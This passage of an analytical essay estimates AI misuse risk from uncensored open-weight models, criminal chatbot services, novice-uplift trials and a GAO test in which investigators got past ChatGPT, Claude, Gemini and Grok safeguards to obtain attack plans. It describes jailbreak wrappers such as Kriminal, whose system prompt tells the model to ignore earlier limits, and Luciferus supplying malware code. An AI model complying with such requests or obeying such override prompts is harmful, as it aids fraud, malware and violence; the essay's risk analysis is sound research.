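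Alice, a company that sells AI safety testing, reports a more extreme case in which the model Nemotron went from refusing every test request to complying with every one. People who download an altered model can therefore expect it to answer most requests, but these tests don't measure how often people make harmful ones.

### From downloads to people

The models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total by September 2025, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

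Of the 1,303 accounts that hosted these models, the top five served 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 served 85.8%. The paper's abstract instead attributes "over 60%" to the top 5% of providers. That would be 65 accounts, which must have served more than the top 20's 85.8%, so the main text's figure for five accounts is the one to use. These figures describe distributors and don't show whether few or many people downloaded the models. Because downloads are so concentrated, a program that repeatedly fetches one popular model can noticeably change the total.

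The definition of "uncensored" affects the download count even more than the model count. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. Seven general-purpose models account for about 73 million of these, or 40%. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million. It counts as uncensored because it has no moderation mechanisms, but most people who downloaded it probably just wanted a free model that was good for its size.

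ThreatDown's narrower definition avoids much of this problem. SiliconANGLE reports that the 6,644 models that fit it had more than 22 million downloads in a 30-day period. That is half the all-time total in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which suggests rapid growth, although the two studies selected models differently.

Even 22 million downloads could come from a modest number of people. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and someone who runs a model on a new cloud machine each time has to download it again. A program that did this every ten minutes would produce 4,320 downloads in 30 days, so about 5,100 such programs could account for the total.

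Getting from downloads to harmful users takes three more numbers:

harmful users = downloads × share made by people ÷ downloads per person × share of those people who want harmful help

If people made 10% of the 22 million downloads, averaging five each, and 1% of those people wanted harmful help, the total would be 4,400 people. If people made half of the downloads, averaging two each, and 20% of them wanted harmful help, it would be 1.1 million. Nobody has measured these percentages or averages, so we can't tell from the download count which total is closer to the truth.

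The share of people who want harmful help is especially hard to guess because there are many reasons to avoid refusals. NPR mentions cybersecurity research and users' complaints that chatbots refuse innocuous requests. Weidmann objects on principle to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. But on one cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended Heretic.

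Models' descriptions are some evidence of how their makers expect people to use them. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models advertised for erotic or other adult roleplay, compared with only 413 for offensive cybersecurity, which includes hacking. But descriptions are evidence about supply, and someone who wants help with fraud may use a model advertised for something else.

Downloads can also understate use. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. People also get models from other sources, and Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five smaller hosting sites.

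### Apps built on uncensored models

An app's code and description can show what its developer wanted to do with a model, which a download can't. 10a Labs searched GitHub and identified 1,643 apps that used an uncensored model, recommended one or set one as the default. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Only 92 apps, or under 6%, were for erotic roleplay or storytelling.

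That last figure shows that the number of apps is a poor measure of use. Roleplay makes up about half of open-weight use on OpenRouter by tokens, but one roleplay app can serve many people, and programmers may prefer to build other things.

10a Labs classed 411 of the apps (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% were ambiguous. Only 257 apps were cybersecurity tools and nine were dedicated malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 belonged to other categories, such as chatbots or erotica. The 25% is a rough estimate, because a language model sorted the apps in a single pass and nobody checked its accuracy.

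In an earlier search, Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review GitHub projects by hand, and they found 229 apps that used uncensored models. The reviewers considered most of them benign and classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all for erotic roleplay or storytelling. That share is a quarter of the later one, even though the standard was broad enough to count erotic story generators as malicious. Some of the difference may reflect a real rise in malicious apps, but the methods differ too much to tell.

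Few of the apps seem to have attracted much attention. GitHub users can bookmark a project by giving it a star, and the 1,643 apps had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. A tool advertised as an "Advanced Malware Generator" had 25. Many projects on GitHub have no regular user except their author. The count of apps would also treat a student's experiment the same as a working criminal tool.

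The growth in apps is easier to interpret than their number. 10a Labs found about 30 new apps a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began to accelerate months before Heretic appeared, so the many models that came later didn't cause it. 10a Labs links it to Ollama, which had made open-weight models easy to install. Ollama's standard library includes an uncensored family called Dolphin, whose models power 30% of the apps. Some developers may have chosen Dolphin because it was convenient, without caring much whether it refused requests. AI has also made apps of every kind quicker to write, so without a comparison with other new projects on GitHub, we can't tell how much of the growth is specific to uncensored models.

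Commercial websites suggest what customers will pay for. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web apps used uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult roleplay and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the roleplay services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users according to statistics on its chat server. The researchers found only 183 accounts that mentioned paying for it. They treat this as a minimum because most customers have no reason to announce a purchase, so the number of paying customers could be anywhere from 183 to more than 14,000.

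### Paid criminal chatbots

Some sellers market chatbots directly to criminals. Customer counts for these services would be unusually good evidence of harmful demand, because someone who pays for a chatbot advertised for fraud is much less likely to be just curious. But outsiders can't count the customers, and the sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate and make many false claims about their products.

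Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) concludes that most of these products are renamed ordinary models, altered open-weight models or jailbreak prompts. *Malla* (2024), a study of earlier criminal AI services, had already found that one called DarkGPT ran on OpenAI's Davinci-003. Rapid7 also describes many services as short-lived or deceptive. The creator of the best-known one, WormGPT, shut it down in August 2023, and unrelated sellers have used the name since. A list of brand names would therefore overstate the number of separate products, and some buyers are themselves scammed.

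Kriminal, a recent example, is on the ordinary web. Subscriptions cost from $12.99 to $99 a month, and extras such as a dossier on a person cost 55 to 90 cents. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal is essentially a jailbreak of other companies' models, although its makers advertise it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The website's code names xAI's Grok as the main model and lists Mistral and Llama models for specialised tasks. When researchers asked the chatbot for its instructions, it produced a system prompt telling the underlying model to ignore any earlier limits.

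Kriminal claims on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified either number, but even if both are accurate, the business is small. Users sent about eight messages each on average, while the cheapest paid plan includes about 200 a month. If 92 subscribers used that full allowance for one month, they would account for all the messages. At the pay-as-you-go price of 10 cents per message, the total would have brought in about $1,840. Most of the "active users" probably tried the free plan and left, and some may have been security researchers.

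The price is another reason to doubt that experienced criminals make up much of the customer base. Venice.ai, which openly sells access to uncensored models, charges 20 cents per million input tokens for one of them, according to 10a Labs. Ten cents would buy 500,000 input tokens there but only one message on Kriminal. Kriminal offers Grok and some extra tools, which may be worth paying for, but a buyer who knew the alternatives would have little reason to pay so much for basic questions.

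Luciferus, another service, appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026. Its seller claims to run a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos couldn't verify this and believes, with low confidence, that the service uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The forum advertisement lists plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website lists plans at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Each website price is about 37% lower, so a general discount may explain the difference.

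Luciferus seems to accept the kinds of requests its seller says it will. Sophos used the cheapest plan to request a simple program for controlling someone else's computer remotely, and the service supplied source code. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether the malware works. There is no public figure for how many customers the service has.

A reliable count of subscribers would still miss most criminals who use AI. Rapid7 says that free tools and stolen access to mainstream services are often still the default at the cheap end of the market. ReliaQuest, a security company that reviewed posts on criminal forums, likewise found that users were focusing on manipulating mainstream models or switching to uncensored open-weight ones. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes curiosity about AI on these forums, along with unverified boasts and scepticism about its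 usefulness.

The companies whose models these products use may have better evidence than the sellers' claims. Kriminal passes its customers' messages to xAI, so xAI's records could show what those customers ask. The messages probably all come through a single account, though, so the records wouldn't show how many people are asking. Other products leave no such record. Trellix, another security company, describes one called APEX AI that buyers run on their own machines. The seller could count the copies sold, but wouldn't know what the buyers ask or how many people share each copy.

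## What the evidence means for threat models and uplift

Flagged messages, downloads and subscriptions are counts of requests or people, but a threat model needs an estimate of harm. The simplest way to get one is to multiply five numbers for each category of misuse:

added harm per year = N × a × c × Δp × L

| Factor | Meaning | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| N | People who use the model | Companies' user counts, or guesswork for downloaded models |
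| a | Share of users who ask for this kind of help in a year | Logs |
| c | Share of askers who would attempt the act | Following askers over time |
| Δp | Added chance that an attempt succeeds because of the model | Trials of people with and without AI |
| L | Average loss from a success | Records of past crimes and disasters |

Logs provide only weak evidence about the second factor, and none about the others. The evidence is weak because people who hold back from asking don't appear in the logs, and the people who do appear aren't a random sample. The last three factors concern what happens after the chat ends.

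Even a perfect log would leave most of the uncertainty in the estimate of harm. Suppose that a, c, Δp and L could each be ten times higher or lower than our best guess, and that the errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four errors of one power of ten make √4 = 2 powers of ten. The estimate could then be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. If we learned a exactly from a log, the other three errors would still make √3 ≈ 1.73 powers of ten, or a factor of 54.

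The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people attempt the act, but a chatbot that makes a crime look easy might encourage more people to try. To allow for this, we replace c × Δp with c₁p₁ − c₀p₀, where c₁ and p₁ are the share who attempt the act and their chance of success with the model, and c₀ and p₀ are the same numbers without it. If the model raises the chance of success from 10% to 12% and the share who try from 1% to 2%, the added harm is seven times what the simple formula gives with the share fixed at 1%. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay sceptical about AI's role in bioterrorism, quotes a version of this worry and asks why AI would make the act look easy when YouTube videos and textbooks hadn't.

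### When a rare category overtakes a common one

All the numbers in this example are invented, although the one-in-a-million rate is close to the rate of poison and bioweapon requests that OpenAI noticed. Suppose a model has 100 million users:

| | Common and mild | Rare and catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who ask | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| People who ask | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Share of askers who act | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
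| Attempts per year | 100,000 | 1 |
| Added chance of success | 5 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Added successes per year | 5,000 | 0.001 |

If each success in the mild category costs its victim $2,000, the model adds $10 million of harm a year. The catastrophic category adds one success every thousand years on average, so its expected harm equals the mild category's if that success costs $10 billion. If it costs $1 billion, the expected harm is $1 million a year, a tenth of the mild category's. If it costs $1 trillion, as a bad pandemic could, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, a hundred times the mild category's.

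Users' requests were the same in both of those results. The crossing point also depends on the other guesses. If only one in 10,000 people who ask would act, the loss has to reach $1 trillion before the catastrophic category matters more. If 20 people per million ask instead of one, a loss of $500 million is enough.

### From asking to acting

Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's chats after the crime. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes several such cases. Logs from the investigation of the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas showed that the perpetrator had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and evading the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three female classmates in May 2025. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada,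 in February 2026, the family of a wounded child sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given the 18-year-old attacker information and assistance. According to an article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, the suspect in a deadly shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for the attack with ChatGPT.

These cases prove that c isn't zero, but they can't tell us how large it is. Everyone in the sample acted, because the attack is what led investigators to the chats. The quantity we want is

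c = attackers who had asked ÷ everyone who asked

and the cases contribute only to the top of the fraction. If four attackers had asked and 400 people had made similar requests, c would be 1%. If 4 million people had, it would be one in a million. Even if every attacker turned out to have consulted a chatbot, almost everyone who consulted one about violence could still be harmless.

A provider could get closer by starting with every user it flagged for attack planning in one month and checking how many of them the police later arrested for violence. The Tumbler Ridge case shows some of the difficulties. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account for breaking its rules but judged that the messages didn't show credible, imminent planning. The attacker then opened a second account. Bans can split a person's record across accounts, and reports to the police may stop attacks that would otherwise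 have counted. The study would also require the provider to give the authorities the names of many innocent users.

Recovered chats are little help in estimating Δp either. A stabbing takes hardly any technical knowledge, so the Finnish attacker might well have managed it without help. The lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge alleges that ChatGPT acted as a confidant and affirmed the attacker's feelings. If that is right, the chatbot may have made the attack more likely by making the attacker more willing, an effect that a test of technical help would miss.

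### Trials of novices with and without AI

Researchers can estimate Δp by giving two groups the same task, letting only one use AI, and comparing their success rates. Benchmarks, which are sets of questions for testing models, can't replace this comparison. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

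*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest physical test so far. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no protocols or human help.

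The main measure was how many people completed all three core steps: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Few people in either group did, and AI made no detectable difference:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
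| Result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The forecasts came from a companion survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Its 77 respondents, including 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, expected AI to add 15 percentage points, so anyone who estimates Δp from expert judgement alone should allow for a large error.

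AI may still have helped participants in the trial. From the counts, the completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, but the rough 95% interval runs from −9 to +6, and an increase of six points would be alarming for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The participants with AI also did better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

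Trials of this size can't detect the small effects that matter for catastrophes. The worked example assumed that the model adds 0.1 percentage points. A trial would need about 900,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, from 6.0% to 6.1%.

AI helped much more with tasks on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), with roughly 17% correct compared with 5%. Experts with only the internet had also taken four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

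This study was only partly randomised. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with programming skills worked in only one condition. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that people better at using AI would have gained more.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested planning instead of biology questions. In this Amazon study, 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using either an unreleased model or ordinary internet search. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both for people who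 used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

Nobody carried out those plans, so the experts' scores are predictions. Still, the study separates good instructions from uplift unusually clearly. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, but in three of the four domains the model didn't make the plans materially better than internet search did.

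*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is a reason to take AI help with hacking and fraud seriously, since those crimes happen mostly on computers. But scores on biology questions can't be used to estimate Δp for phishing.

Relative results like "4.16 times" also need a baseline before they can go into the formula. If a novice has a one in 10,000 chance of completing an attack unaided, multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds 0.4 successes per 10,000 attempts, and multiplying it by 4.16 adds about 3.2. But small gains can compound. If an attack has five independent steps and AI makes each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes more than five times as likely to succeed. A real attack also includes steps that the trials left out, such as obtaining the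 materials without attracting attention.

All of this evidence is aging quickly. The newest models in the laboratory trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the last weeks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have more practice using them, so the trial's estimate may well be too low for a novice today.

### Tests of what chatbots will say

In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid. Every chatbot's safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending the account, but the investigators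 got around them with common techniques and had a plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours. They then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the information was good enough to use.

The investigators' test is strong evidence that a persistent tester could get past the safeguards of the most popular chatbots. It doesn't measure demand for harmful help such as bomb plans, because the investigators made the requests as part of their job.

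GAO's test doesn't measure uplift either. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the companies' objection that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. They are right, though they have an interest in saying so. GAO could have given the same scenarios to similar investigators who had only a search engine, then asked experts to grade both sets of plans without knowing their source. The companies' other objections are weaker. For example, SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, noted that GAO had used a paid American account, which it considers lower-risk, but an attacker could presumably buy one too.

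The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN ran a similar test of ten chatbots, with researchers posing as people interested in violence. Security Management reports that eight of the chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, and that Perplexity assisted in all of its responses. Perplexity's 100% rate is a share of prompts the researchers wrote, so it can't be used to estimate how many of its users get such help or how likely an attack is to succeed.

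Such tests do bear on Δp in one way, since a chatbot that never gives useful help can't raise anyone's chance of success. But we already know that uncensored models sometimes give useful help, because altered models comply with most harmful requests. The open questions are how many people want the help and how much difference it makes.

### Does the amount of erotica mean that misuse fears are overdone?

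Nearly nine in ten of WildChat's flagged messages were sexual, and most of those were probably fiction. For years, people have been able to download models that refuse almost nothing, and the best laboratory trial found no significant uplift. From this evidence, one could reasonably conclude that people mainly want uncensored models for erotica and that the talk of weapons is a distraction.

*Propaganda or Science* gives this view a firmer basis by setting two requirements for any argument for restricting open models. AI must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and lacking that information must be a real obstacle to the crime. The essay compares biological weapons with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium rather than learning the physics. It reviewed the evidence on biological weapons in one prominent policy paper and found that none of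 it met these requirements.

The essay predates the trials. The control group in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' trial had the internet but was only about a quarter as accurate as the group with AI, so on those problems AI did provide something that novices couldn't easily find. It is still doubtful that lack of information is the main obstacle, because few people in Hong's trial finished the laboratory work even with AI.

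The argument from erotica has a simpler flaw, which is that it treats a share of flagged messages as a measure of risk. That share depends on how many people write erotica, which has no bearing on how many want to build a weapon. If everyone who writes erotica left WildChat, the non-sexual share of flagged messages would rise from about 11% to 100% with no additional dangerous requests.

This view is right that sexual fiction about invented adults shouldn't count as misuse, but the rest of it doesn't hold up. Someone who accepts the whole view would release open-weight models by default and hold one back only if a trial showed uplift over a search engine. They would monitor narrowly, since scanning millions of private stories for sexual words intrudes on many people and finds few criminals. They would also want safety tests to count how often a model refuses harmless requests.

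### Catastrophic misuse and open-weight release

A tiny number of attackers can outweigh everyone else in the logs if they can cause large enough losses. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* applies this reasoning to models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its rough guess is that releasing such models with open weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had the same ability. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

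Most of the estimate comes from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people. It puts the increase at somewhat more than 0.1% per year. An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33% or some chance of pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. The essay also mentions that one attack might inspire others. It describes the estimate as very uncertain and heavily dependent on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

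We can't settle that from logs or from the absence of attacks. If three years passed without an AI-assisted biological attack, we could only conclude from the rule of three that such attacks happen less than about once a year. The essay's argument requires a rate hundreds of times lower.

Open-weight release makes errors harder to correct. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a company can update the filters on a closed model, cut off a user or shut the service down, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Nobody can monitor private use, so release also removes much of the evidence that would show whether it was a mistake.

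*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* concludes that people who worry most about AI taking control from humans shouldn't campaign against releasing models at this level. It argues that open weights help outside researchers make AI safer and help the public see what AI can do, which probably reduces a larger risk. The essay doesn't advocate release either, because it predicts many deaths and describes the benefits as uncertain. It predicts that open weights will become clearly harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

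One reader argued that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models because smaller ones were enough for most experiments, which would reduce the estimated benefit of open release. Another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them, which would reduce the estimated harm. GAO's test raises another problem because the estimate compares open models with closed ones that have good safeguards. If attackers can get past those safeguards, open release adds less harm than the estimate implies. GAO didn't test biological weapons, though, and companies may guard that subject more closely.

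Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, which is how much a new model adds to what people can already do. Zhang gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were already about as good. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison in a test with 20 novices, where the average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, an existing model. That comparison is relevant to whether releasing Beam makes things worse, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody worked without AI.

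Marginal comparisons can also hide a growing risk. If each of ten successive releases makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases make success about 2.6 times as likely. A company should therefore compare its model with the internet alone as well as with the latest competing model.

Someone who puts preventing catastrophe first would require a test before any open-weight release and withhold models above a set level of danger. For models below that level, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests leaving sensitive virology out of the training data, which it guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. Monitoring would focus on finding and reading a handful of dangerous requests. It would miss people who run a model at home, so companies that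 make DNA to order should also screen their customers and orders, which works regardless of which model gave the advice.

The tests would have to measure whether people succeed at realistic tasks, using a version of the model with its refusals removed. Zhang recommends that researchers first specify the attacker, including their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A trial of undergraduates with no laboratory experience can't rule out a danger from trained biologists. Even a well-designed trial gives limited reassurance. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

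### Harms to individuals

The formula is much easier to apply to some kinds of abuse. When somebody asks for a sexualised picture of a classmate and the model produces it, the abuse has already happened. The share of askers who act is therefore close to one, and the added chance of success is the chance that the model complies minus the chance that the person would have got the picture some other way. We can learn most of what we need to know from logs and simple tests.

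The number of additional cases can also be large. Fontana's team confirmed that 4.2% of the users who had asked Grok for a picture requested intimate images of real people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an image tool has 10 million users, 1% of them ask for such an image each year, and half of those who ask would not have got one without the tool. That makes 50,000 additional cases a year. If each causes $10,000 of harm, the total is $500 million a year, as much as the catastrophic category in the earlier example would add if a successful attack cost $500 billion.

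The recovered chats also offer some support for this view, because threat models that concentrate on pandemics would have missed all of these cases. The attackers used or planned to use knives, guns and explosives against classmates and other people nearby.

One good reply is that harms to individuals are easier to count than catastrophes, but that doesn't make them more important. If the guess of 100,000 expected deaths a year is even roughly right, those deaths outweigh the $500 million by a factor of at least 200. Another good reply is that some of Grok's users would have found a specialist undressing tool instead, though the surge after editing became easy suggests that many would not have bothered.

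These harms call for different measures from those aimed at weapons. Withholding a text model's weights would do little about faked nudes. Developers of open-weight image and video models could leave sexual images out of the training data, and hosting sites could remove versions that people advertise for undressing others. Companies that run image services could act against repeat users, who accounted for more than half of the confirmed Grok cases. They would also need a quick way for victims to report images, because software often can't tell whether the person in a photo has consented.

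Testing what a model will produce works well when the output is itself the abuse, as with sexualised images made without consent, but it is a poor way to estimate the danger of a bomb plan. Testers could use photos of consenting adults, ask for sexualised versions both bluntly and in the innocent-sounding words that many Grok users chose, and report how often the tool complies.
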